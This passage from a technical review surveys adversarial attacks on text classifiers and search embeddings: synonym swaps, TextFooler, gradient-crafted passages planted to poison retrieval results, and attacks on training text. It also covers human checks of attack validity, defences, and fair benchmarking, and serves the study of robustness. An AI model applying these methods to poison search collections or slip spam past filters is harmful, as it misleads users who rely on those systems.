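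Model size was a more practical predictor of robustness within one family. On NQ, misspellings caused a 17.4% loss for the Qwen3 embedding with 0.6 billion parameters and a 10.1% loss for the one with 8 billion. The larger versions were generally more robust to synonyms too. Size is a poor predictor across families. For example, ReasonEmbed has 8 billion parameters and lost far more to typos than GTE, which has 7 billion.

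### Random swaps and chosen ones

The synonym swaps in these search tests were chosen at random, without testing which did the most damage, so an honest user could lose the same 22–27% through an unlucky choice of words. An attacker who can watch the search results could do more damage. The difference between random and targeted swaps is large for classifiers, as RoBERTa's results under random WordNet swaps and PWWS showed. Similarly, BGE-M3 lost about a quarter of its search quality to a random synonym, but kept almost no accuracy as a film-review classifier when Wang and Lin attacked it with TextFooler.

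Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, directly measured the difference between random and chosen swaps, but in language models rather than embeddings. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and scored each by its prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On unaltered Wikipedia text, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92.

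The chosen swaps were made at random token positions. The model's gradients were used to find 50 promising replacements for each position, and the most harmful was kept. The random swaps put random tokens in the same positions.

| Share of tokens changed | Loss with random tokens | Loss with chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 |

The chosen tokens did about 1.6 times as much damage, measured as the increase over 3.92, and they did more damage in all six models. The gap probably understates what an attacker gains, because the search could choose the replacements but not the positions, and finding the right word to replace is a large part of what TextFooler and PWWS do. However, the replacements could be any token, and an attacker limited to synonyms has far fewer to choose from.

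Of the six changes Chan and colleagues tested, replacing words with synonyms gave the lowest prediction loss. With 30% of the words affected, the loss was 5.43 for WordNet synonyms, 7.19 for typos and 7.38 for random words. On a second measure, how much the model's continuation of the text changed, shuffling a stretch of text did slightly less damage than synonyms.

They also followed the changes through the model's layers. Typos and random characters changed the internal vectors most, while shuffling left them fairly similar. The comparison is rough for synonyms because a synonym may split into a different number of tokens than the original word, so vectors at the same position may belong to different words.

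Random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens the same, which let Chan and colleagues also study GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the small units that carry information from one position to another. They ran the model on altered text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired the most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between copying and repair for random tokens. An embedding that reads only the state at the last token gets all its information about earlier words through attention heads, so the heads might be a place to look for how damage spreads. Chan and colleagues didn't test any embeddings, and their method doesn't cover synonyms.

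#### Planted passages

The search tests by Li and colleagues include one attack with a real search behind it, though it doesn't use synonyms. The attacker plants passages of 50 tokens in the collection and adjusts each token, using the embedding's own gradients, so that the passage resembles as many queries as possible. With 50 planted passages among millions, at least one reached the top 20 results for this share of new queries:

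| Embedding | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever is easy to attack because it doesn't scale its vectors to the same length, so a passage with a very long vector can score well for many queries. The zeros for GTE show that this search failed, but a different one might succeed. Passages made for one embedding reached the top 20 of another for fewer than 1% of queries, so an attacker needs a copy of the target model, which anyone can download for all of these embeddings.

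The ranking here is very different from the ranking for synonyms, where the embeddings were nearly tied. GTE was the most robust overall across both kinds of test. Li and colleagues couldn't find out why, because its developers haven't published the details of its training.

### Altered training texts in graph networks

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) is a rare comparison of old and new embeddings on the same task. The task is to classify items with a graph neural network, which combines each item's own vector with those of its neighbours. Three of the data sets (Cora, Pubmed and a set of arXiv papers from 2023) contain scientific papers linked by citations, and the fourth contains Amazon products that people buy together. The older embeddings were bag-of-words for Cora and the products, TF-IDF for Pubmed and word2vec for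 the arXiv papers. Ma and colleagues compared these with eight newer ways of embedding the text.

The study used BERT-Attack to reword the training items, which were 10% of each data set, and left the test items unchanged. The attack had no access to the models under test. The results therefore measure how well a system learns from reworded examples, not whether rewording can fool a trained system.

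Averaging their published results over the three types of graph network gives these relative losses of accuracy:

| Data | Older embedding | ModernBERT | E5-Large | Linq | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Pubmed | 0.3% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Products | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| arXiv 2023 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.2% |

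Ma and colleagues conclude that the newer embeddings are more robust than the older ones. That holds on average for E5-Large, Linq and OpenAI's embedding, but ModernBERT did worse than bag-of-words on Cora and worse than TF-IDF on Pubmed. With one type of graph network, ModernBERT lost 8% to 11% on Pubmed under all three text attacks, even one that only changes letters and hardly affected anything else. Part of its Pubmed loss is therefore probably due to a clean-text score that was high by chance. With that network excluded, ModernBERT still lost 2.9% on Pubmed.

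These losses in accuracy are all small, and in some cases accuracy rose after the attack. The attack altered the text of only a tenth of the items, and each item's vector is mixed with those of its neighbours, which reduces the effect of the changes. Attacks that added or removed links reduced accuracy far more.

The gap in ordinary accuracy matters more. On the 2023 arXiv papers, with the simplest graph network, accuracy after the attack was 56.0% for word2vec, 68.7% for ModernBERT and 71.9% for E5-Large. These papers appeared after the training data of many of the newer models ended, so the lead is unlikely to come from having memorized the test papers.

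### Training sentence embeddings to resist rewording

Most sentence encoders and search embeddings learn by contrastive training, which offers an obvious way to teach them about synonyms. The training takes a text, a partner that should be close to it, and some other texts that should be further away. If s is the similarity to the partner and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to the other texts, the usual loss is

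−ln [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ]

where τ is a small constant such as 0.1. To train for robustness, one uses an altered copy of the text as the partner.

The choice of other texts used in training makes a big difference. Suppose "a dull film" has a similarity of 0.80 to its altered copy "a dreary film", and 0.30 and 0.10 to two unrelated sentences. The loss is only 0.008, so training will hardly change the embedding. Adding "a thrilling film", with a similarity of 0.85, raises the loss to 0.98, and training then strongly pushes "dreary" closer and "thrilling" away. Once the embedding can separate film reviews from weather reports, random sentences do little to improve how it handles synonyms. Training then needs similar sentences that differ by one important word.

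Earlier researchers have mostly trained search embeddings to handle typos. Li and colleagues recommend training on paraphrases next, with a loss that keeps the vectors of a query and its rewording close together, because synonyms hurt every model family they tested. Their two training experiments changed the spread of the vectors and the direction in which the model reads, and neither used reworded text. The approach they recommend worked well in the word vectors that Yang and colleagues retrained and in the classifiers that Formento and colleagues fine-tuned. Any such training would need to be tested with synonyms from a source not used in training, which Yang and colleagues didn't do for their retrained vectors.

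## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Accuracy under attack measures robustness only if a person would still give the altered texts their original labels. When TextFooler alters a positive review and BERT classifies the new version as negative, the test counts this as an error. But if a person would also call the new version negative, or find it meaningless, the changed prediction is not evidence that BERT is fragile.

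Some published examples change the meaning of the original text substantially. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review in which TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label. In another review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English but hardly negative. Jin and colleagues also list bad swaps of their own, such as "testify the ransom money" for "shows the ransom money".

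Keeping a text's meaning is a different requirement from keeping its label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In a sentence-pair task, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid, but "a girl is running" does not, though the two are close in meaning. In a film review, replacing "ride" with "motorbike" spoils the meaning but does not change whether the review is positive.

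### Asking people

Jin and colleagues had two human judges per task check TextFooler's output. The judges saw 100 altered film-review sentences that fooled a recurrent network and 100 altered SNLI pairs that fooled BERT. Their labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on the pairs. They rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs, on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar").

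Morris and colleagues think that asking people whether two sentences are similar overstates how well an attack preserves meaning, because people will call sentences similar if they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

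Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached the most negative conclusion, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp, then had crowdworkers rate single word replacements rather than whole texts. For each attack, workers saw 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 within an 11-word stretch of text, with the change highlighted. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 to 7, where 5 is "somewhat agree". Ten workers rated each pair shown alone, and five rated each pair in context. In a trial run, many workers agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a warning example and rejected workers who failed similar test pairs.

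These are the ratings in context:

| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. It is a calculation, since nobody rated the complete texts. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is good. If q is the share of good replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

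share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

Suppose 10% of TextFooler's successful attacks change one word, 10% change two and 80% change three. With q = 0.24, the sum is 0.024 + 0.006 + 0.011, or about 4%.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, and argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably lower still, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the share could also be higher, because some words have many true synonyms and others have none, so good replacements may cluster in certain texts. If 24% of the texts had only good replacements and the rest had only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid. The definition of a valid attack is also strict, because one bad replacement, such as "motorbike", invalidates an attack even if the rest of the review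 makes the verdict clear.

In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Herel (2022) had three annotators judge whether the original and altered texts belonged in the same group, such as positive film reviews. TextFooler fooled BERT on 74 of 99 film-review sentences, but the annotators rejected 20 of those 74 altered sentences (27%). They rejected 32% of the successful attacks on hateful tweets and 38% of those on offensive tweets.

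Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, then asked five annotators whether the two texts had a similar meaning. This time the target was RoBERTa:

| Data | TextFooler's success rate | Success rate after human checking | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
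| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

The target and the sample also changed, so the question's wording can't explain all of the difference from the thesis. Still, the overall pattern is plausible. On short texts, perhaps a third of TextFooler's successful attacks change the label for a human reader, well over half change the meaning, and nearly all contain at least one replacement that people dislike. A classifier's robustness concerns the label, so the estimate of 96% to 99% is too pessimistic here, and Jin and colleagues' figures are probably too optimistic.

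### Why the automatic check misses bad replacements

TextFooler and BAE compare the altered sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is itself an embedding with its own weaknesses. Herel and colleagues found that it gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty". They attribute this to the encoder's training, which consists mostly of predicting text from its surroundings and so, like word2vec's, places opposites close together.

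Hauser and colleagues list the attacks' thresholds for this score as 0.878 for TextFooler, 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack, while PWWS has no such check. With a score of 0.90, the swap from "good" to "bad" would pass TextFooler's check. The list of candidates normally prevents this swap, because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. BAE has no such protection, and it received the worst ratings in the table despite its stricter threshold.

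Herel tested the encoder on 565 pairs of original and altered texts that annotators had labelled as having the same meaning or not. With a threshold of 0.95, it classified between 54% and 63% of the pairs correctly, depending on the version and the data set. The two labels were roughly equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The test is somewhat unfair to the encoder, because most of the pairs came from TextFooler, which had already used the encoder to discard the obvious cases.

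When the encoder wrongly judges that an altered text has kept its meaning, a correct answer by the classifier can be counted as an error. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side, from which the statement "Two men are sitting down" follows. An attack changed the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly answered that the two sentences contradict each other. The encoder gave the original and altered statements a similarity score of 0.93, so an ordinary test would count the classifier's answer as a failure.

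Morris measured how often this can happen by attacking the encoder directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. Across nine classifiers, ordinary attacks using WordNet synonyms succeeded more than twice as often as the attacks on the encoder, so Morris concludes that most adversarial examples are probably real classifier errors. This helps correct the 96% to 99% estimate, but no one checked whether the WordNet swaps kept the meaning, and the low ratings for PWWS suggest that many don't.

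TextFooler's code also weakens its similarity check by comparing each trial with the previous version of the text instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. Hauser and colleagues found that the check as written barely reduced TextFooler's success rate, while a check that always used the original text reduced it much more. On AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 88.8% of texts with no similarity check, 85.0% with the check as written, and 25.0% when the check always used the original. On Yelp, the figures were 91.4%, 90.5% and 49.2%.

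### Stricter attacks

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler called TFAdjusted. They used human ratings to choose new thresholds, 0.90 for the similarity of the swapped words and 0.98 for the sentences, and added a grammar checker. (Jin and colleagues' paper gives TextFooler's word threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both list it as 0.5.) The success rates against BERT collapsed:

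| Data | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Average ratings for how well the altered texts kept their meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

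Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that really preserve meaning. But Hauser and colleagues point out that a strict filter also rejects good replacements, since their workers accepted many swaps that fall below the new thresholds. In human checks by Herel and colleagues on film-review sentences, TextFooler produced an altered text that people accepted for 41.5% of the sentences. TFAdjusted, the stricter version, succeeded on only 0.3% with the same encoder, so it missed most of the acceptable attacks.

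Herel and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder instead of tightening the threshold. Their encoder averages the sentence vectors of seven small fastText classifiers, trained on labelled data for tasks such as sentiment and emotion, and gives the swap from "good" to "bad" a score of 0.63. With this check, the share of film-review sentences for which TextFooler found an acceptable attack rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. Estimates of how often a meaning-preserving attack fools a BERT-type classifier on these sentences therefore range from about 10% to about 60%, and the higher ones come from direct human checks of the altered texts. RoBERTa is vulnerable to synonym swaps, but attacks that keep the meaning succeed less often than TextFooler's headline figure of 96.4%.

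### Can a simple defence stop the rest?

Hauser and colleagues argue that many attacks work only because they feed BERT text unlike anything in its training data. On AG News, TextFooler's replacement words occurred a median of 18 times in the training set, compared with 736 for the original words. They therefore trained BERT on text of this kind. For each batch, their method marks up to 40% of the words as important and swaps them for words with a counter-fitted similarity above 0.5, favouring the less similar ones. It then adds the altered copies to the batch.

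In a second step, at prediction time, the program makes eight copies of the text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each with similar words, and adds up BERT's scores for the copies. This resembles the voting that Ye and colleagues used for certification, but it doesn't prove that the prediction is robust.

| Data | TextFooler, ordinary BERT | With altered training texts | With both steps | Clean accuracy, before and after |
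|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% | 94.6% → 93.8% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% | 97.3% → 96.6% |

PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%. However, Hauser and colleagues had first limited them to replacements with a similarity above 0.5, and this limit alone cut BERT-Attack's success on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%.

The figures below 5% come from attacks that searched for texts that fooled BERT without the second step. The researchers then applied that step to the texts they had found, so the figures do not show how the finished system would perform against an attacker who can query it. Hauser and colleagues say that such an attack remains untested, though they expect it to be difficult because the random copies would confuse the search for important words. The middle column is the safer guide to what their training achieves, which is a large gain on Yelp and a moderate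 one on AG News.

### Models on texts that passed a human check

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether bad replacements explain all of the models' errors, in which case models would do well once people had removed them. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 methods, some of them written by hand, and covers five tasks, including sentiment and sentence pairs. They report that about 90% of the examples from existing attack algorithms changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

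That figure overstates how many examples people rejected, because automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of them. The filters removed examples that did not fool all three of the models used to build the benchmark, and those in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. About 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four annotators agreed, and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label from the original. People therefore rejected roughly half to 70% of what they saw, in line with the checks by Herel and colleagues. Before filtering, annotators agreed much more often about the sentiment of texts from TextBugger, which uses typos, than about the sentiment of texts from TextFooler.

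Models still did poorly on the examples that survived:

| Model (large version) | Ordinary tasks | All filtered examples | Filtered TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 |

ELECTRA and T5 are also pre-trained transformers, and the scores are averages over the tasks, out of 100. Training with FreeLB, which adds noise to the word vectors, helped RoBERTa only slightly, raising its score from 50.2 to 50.5.

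This is good evidence that real weaknesses remain after careful filtering. It doesn't show how common they are, because the benchmark contains only attacks that worked. On SST-2, TextFooler fooled the models used to build the benchmark on 95.4% of texts, but only 9.0% of texts yielded an example that passed every filter. The 9.0% is too low an estimate for a single model, because each example had to fool three models.

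### What an attacker needs

A spam attack works if "gargantuan discounts" gets past the filter and the reader still clicks the link, regardless of how a crowdworker would rate the synonym. Morris and colleagues make the same point about people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker, however, needs an essay that is grammatical and doesn't look suspicious. On film-review sentences, judges could tell TextFooler's texts from real ones 69.2% of the time and TFAdjusted's 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

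For a spam or abuse filter, then, the loose attacks are closer to the real threat than the strict ones, as long as the altered message still serves its sender's purpose. An insult that has become harmless has failed, and annotators rejected between a third and three quarters of the altered tweets in the two studies by Herel. Someone testing such a filter could ask people a more direct question, such as whether the altered message would still offend or sell.

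### Effects on the ranking of embeddings

Loose constraints can hide real differences between embeddings. Suppose an attack can try 300 altered versions of a text, of which only 30 keep its meaning. Embedding A's classifier is wrong on 1% of the versions that keep the meaning and embedding B's on 5%, and both classifiers change their answer on 10% of the other 270. If the attack may use all 300 versions, both classifiers' accuracy falls to almost zero. If it may use only the 30 that keep the meaning, A's classifier withstands the attack on 0.99^30 of texts, or 74%, and B's on 0.95^30, or 21%.

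In many published comparisons, the gaps between models are mostly noise because the attacks leave all of them with very low accuracy. Under TextFooler, for example, the GloVe networks that Jin and colleagues tested and the encoders that Wang and Lin compared fell below 10% accuracy on most data sets. On AdvGLUE's filtered TextFooler examples, the models are almost 25 points apart, although they differ by only about seven on ordinary tasks. Part of that spread may arise because Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts those two at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses.

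Replacements that change a text's meaning can also make a worse embedding look more robust. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling", a classifier that still answers "positive" counts as robust, even though it has missed a real change in the review. This would happen often with an embedding that barely distinguishes opposites.

The stricter tests don't show which embeddings are more robust either. Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted only on BERT, Hauser and colleagues tested only BERT, and Herel and colleagues ran their checks only on RoBERTa. A classifier on GloVe or TF-IDF vectors might look just as robust under the same constraints, so "BERT is Robust!" is not evidence that BERT is more robust than older embeddings.

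The constraints also affect how attacks rank. BERT lost far more accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler than under the genetic attack, but TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse replacements. When Morris and colleagues tested both searches on MR with the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Its success rate was 95.0%, against 91.1% for TextFooler's search, under TextFooler's constraints, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

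## Why results from different papers do not line up, and how to run a fair comparison

Published figures for BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences under TextFooler range from 3.9% to 13.8%, although the papers give the model, the data and the attack the same names. Testers can remove most causes of such gaps, but this is usually impossible from published figures alone because papers often leave out important settings.

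### The choice of attack

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained ten language models to recognise biased text. They used three data sets, covering hate speech, political bias and gender bias, each with two equally common labels and 1,000 test texts. They then attacked the models with A2T and TextFooler. The table shows the share of correct answers on gender bias that each attack turned into errors, for six of the models:

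| Model | Clean accuracy | A2T | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.3% | 16.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 78.0% | 25.4% | 66.7% |
| BERT | 76.8% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| BERT-large | 74.3% | 33.6% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% | 24.8% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.7% | 26.9% | 73.8% |

A2T flipped a quarter of the correct answers from one BERT model, while TextFooler flipped well over half for the same model. The ranking of models also changes with the attack. RoBERTa is second best under A2T and second worst under TextFooler, while BERT-large is worst under A2T and third best under TextFooler.

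Turbal and colleagues attribute A2T's weakness to its use of gradients to decide which words to replace. That may be part of the reason, but A2T and TextFooler also check sentence similarity differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the gradients. Many pairs of attacks in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* pose the same problem because they can differ in constraints, candidates and search all at once.

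Formento and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time when they compared sources of candidate words. Every attack also had the same similarity limit and the same caps on queries and changed words. Plain GloVe did the most damage, leaving BERT with 5.8% accuracy, compared with 32.6% for the mildest source. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT with two of the four sources and less accurate with the other two, but the gap was never more than three percentage points.

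A fair test needs at least two sources of candidate replacement words. If an embedding leads with one source and trails with the other, the tester should report both results, because an average would hide the reversal.

### Different programs with the same name

TextAttack's *TextBugger* code can insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, substitute a lookalike character, or replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours. A comment in the code quotes the original paper, which takes the neighbours from GloVe, but the code calls the library's standard word swap, which Formento and colleagues point out uses counter-fitted vectors. They used GloVe in their own tests, and their table labels the attack only by the name of its word-swap component.

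This may explain why papers disagree about which attack is stronger. TextBugger did more damage than TextFooler in tests by Formento and colleagues, but less on average in tests by Wang and Lin.

TextFooler has a similar problem with its sentence check. According to a comment in TextAttack's version, the original code compares two sentence vectors by the angle between them but forgets to divide that angle by π. Its limit of 0.5 therefore allows angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. With the division included, the same limit is 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841. As a cosine it is 0.878, which is the figure Hauser and colleagues list. A reader who sees 0.5, 0.84 and 0.878 in three papers could think the third test is the strictest, although all three are the same.

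TextAttack's version also compares only a 15-word stretch of text, and skips the check altogether for texts shorter than that. This could account for an odd result in Formento and colleagues' paper. They attacked BERT on film-review sentences with increasingly strict limits on the angle:

| Largest angle allowed | BERT's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 14.0% |
| 15 degrees | 40.4% |
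| 7.5 degrees | 62.2% |
| 3.75 degrees | 62.2% |
| 1.875 degrees | 62.2% |

Requiring an angle of less than two degrees should rule out almost every word swap, yet the attack still fooled BERT on 28% of the sentences it had classified correctly. If the attack code skipped this check for short sentences, the remaining successes are probably on those sentences. Models would look less robust on data sets of short texts partly because the check was not applied.

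To make results comparable, papers can publish their attack settings and altered texts along with their scores. Readers can then check whether two attacks with the same name allowed the same word swaps.

### How hard the attack searches

A weak attack makes a robust classifier and a fragile one look alike. Formento and colleagues varied the number of candidates that TextFooler could try for each word, and compared an ordinary BERT with one that they had trained with their defence, SemRoDe:

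| Candidates per word | Ordinary BERT, under attack | BERT with SemRoDe, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% |

The defence seems useless with one candidate per word but adds almost 26 points with 50. Raising the number from 100 to 150 changed neither figure, which suggests that this search had run out of useful swaps.

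A small search can also exaggerate the value of a defence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests a search embedding before and after training against simple text manipulations. The smaller attack kept eight versions of a text at each step and tried eight variants of each for up to 128 steps, or 8,192 attempts. The larger one kept 16 versions and tried 16 variants of each for up to 512 steps, or 131,072 attempts. The training seemed to lower the attack's success rate much more when measured with the smaller attack.

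Query limits also change the ranking of attacks. In *TextHacker* (2022), the genetic attack and the particle swarm attack did poorly against BERT on IMDB reviews with 2,000 queries or fewer, then improved quickly as the limit rose. A test that stops at 2,000 queries would make BERT look fairly robust to both.

A fixed query limit also covers less of a long text than of a short one. Formento and colleagues avoided this by setting the limit to the number of words times the number of candidates per word, so with 50 candidates a 20-word sentence gets 1,000 queries and a 200-word review gets 10,000. A tester should do the same, and report results for short and long texts separately.

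A sensible way to choose the limit is to keep doubling it until accuracy stops falling. If that isn't practical, the result is valid only for an attacker with the same limit, which may be enough for a filter's owner.

### The measure and the starting accuracy

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can give different rankings, as they did for the invented pipelines A and B, and this also happens with real models. On gender bias, averaged over the two attacks, RoBERTa-large had the higher accuracy under attack (40.1%, against 38.3% for BERT-large), but BERT-large had the lower, and so better, attack success rate (48.5%, against 50.3% for RoBERTa-large).

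If a paper reports the number of texts, the number classified correctly before the attack, the number attacked and the number fooled, readers can calculate both accuracy under attack and attack success rate.

Some researchers, such as Hsieh and colleagues, attack only the texts that every classifier labeled correctly before any words were changed. This gives all the classifiers the same starting point, but it removes the harder texts, where a more accurate embedding would have shown its advantage. The results are useful as a second table but would be a poor replacement for the first.

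### Changes other than the embedding

The phishing study compared TF-IDF under logistic regression with a fine-tuned DistilBERT, so the embedding, the classifier and the amount of training data all differed. Even a large gap between the two could not have been attributed to the embedding. In the transfer tests by Yuan and colleagues, the type of network mattered more than the embedding, which suggests that attributing such a gap to the embedding can be a serious mistake.

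Training history is easier to overlook. Turbal and colleagues set out to measure its effect. They fine-tuned each model on a small training set for the target task, 600 texts, either directly or after first training it on 12,000 texts from one of the other two tasks. These are the results for BERT on gender bias:

| Trained first on | Clean accuracy | A2T success rate | TextFooler success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
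| Nothing else | 76.8% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| Political bias | 76.5% | 39.0% | 77.3% |
| Hate speech | 79.2% | 35.4% | 71.6% |

Training BERT on political bias first barely changed its accuracy on ordinary texts but made it much easier to fool. Under TextFooler, the versions with and without this training differ by 15.5 points, more than the 12-point gap between the best and worst of the six models in the earlier table.

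Across six training sequences and two attacks, the extra training raised the attack success rate in 11 of 12 cases for BERT and all 12 for RoBERTa, but in only 5 of 12 for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less. This holds for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, but the medium GPT-2 got worse more often than the small one. They also fine-tuned the billion-parameter models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, so size and training method changed together.

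Their remedy of putting altered texts into a tenth of the training data had mixed results. They trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, then attacked it with A2T on all three. With the altered texts, the attack's success rate was lower on gender bias (26.4%, versus 33.1% without them) and slightly lower on political bias, but higher on hate speech (25.3% versus 21.6%). They nonetheless describe the benefit as greatest on the first data set, hate speech.

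That experiment also used A2T to attack BERT trained only on hate speech. The success rate was 30.6%, compared with 42.2% in the main results. The two BERTs probably saw different amounts of training data, but whatever the cause, two results from the same paper can differ by more than ten points.

A fair comparison removes these causes by starting every embedding from a named public version, training every classifier on the same texts, and keeping everything above the embedding the same.

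### Direct and transferred attacks

A fixed set of altered texts is easy to reuse and gives every classifier identical inputs, but it favours classifiers that make different mistakes from the model the attack was designed to fool. The phishing study used a fixed set of altered emails.

Li and colleagues found that their planted passages almost never worked by transfer. They considered a middle option, in which the attacker trains a copy of the target model and attacks the copy, but rejected it because a poor copy would make the target look safer than it is, and a good copy of a model with billions of parameters is expensive to train.

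Direct attacks test a system against an attacker who can query or download it, and transferred attacks test it against one who can't and has to guess what will fool it. A paper that runs only one type covers only one of these cases.

### Models and libraries change

Li and colleagues took their query changes from an earlier study but could not repeat all of them. One category had two methods: removing stop words and using a language model to turn keywords into natural questions. That model is no longer publicly available, so they kept only stop-word removal. They also replaced the earlier study's misspelling method with a broader one. Two of the five categories therefore have the same names in both studies but cover different changes.

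Hosted models make results harder to reproduce, because the provider decides how long a version stays online. *LBA*, for example, uses GPT-4o to judge whether altered texts still deserve their original labels, and those scores will be hard to reproduce once OpenAI withdraws the version used. The same applies to any test of a commercial embedding.

If testers save the altered texts, the vectors and every prediction, a test can still be checked after its models are no longer available. They should also record the versions of the attack library and the embedding. When a new embedding comes out, testers should rerun the old ones alongside it instead of copying their old scores.

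### An audit of a 0% attack success rate

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* contains a striking result. TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, while the success rate was 0% for RoBERTa and for Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Taken at face value, this would settle the choice between BERT and RoBERTa. The counts behind the percentages tell a different story:

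| Model | Attack | Right before the attack | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 48 of 100 | 45 |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 7 of 20 | 7 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 35% | 0 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 7 of 20 | 0 |

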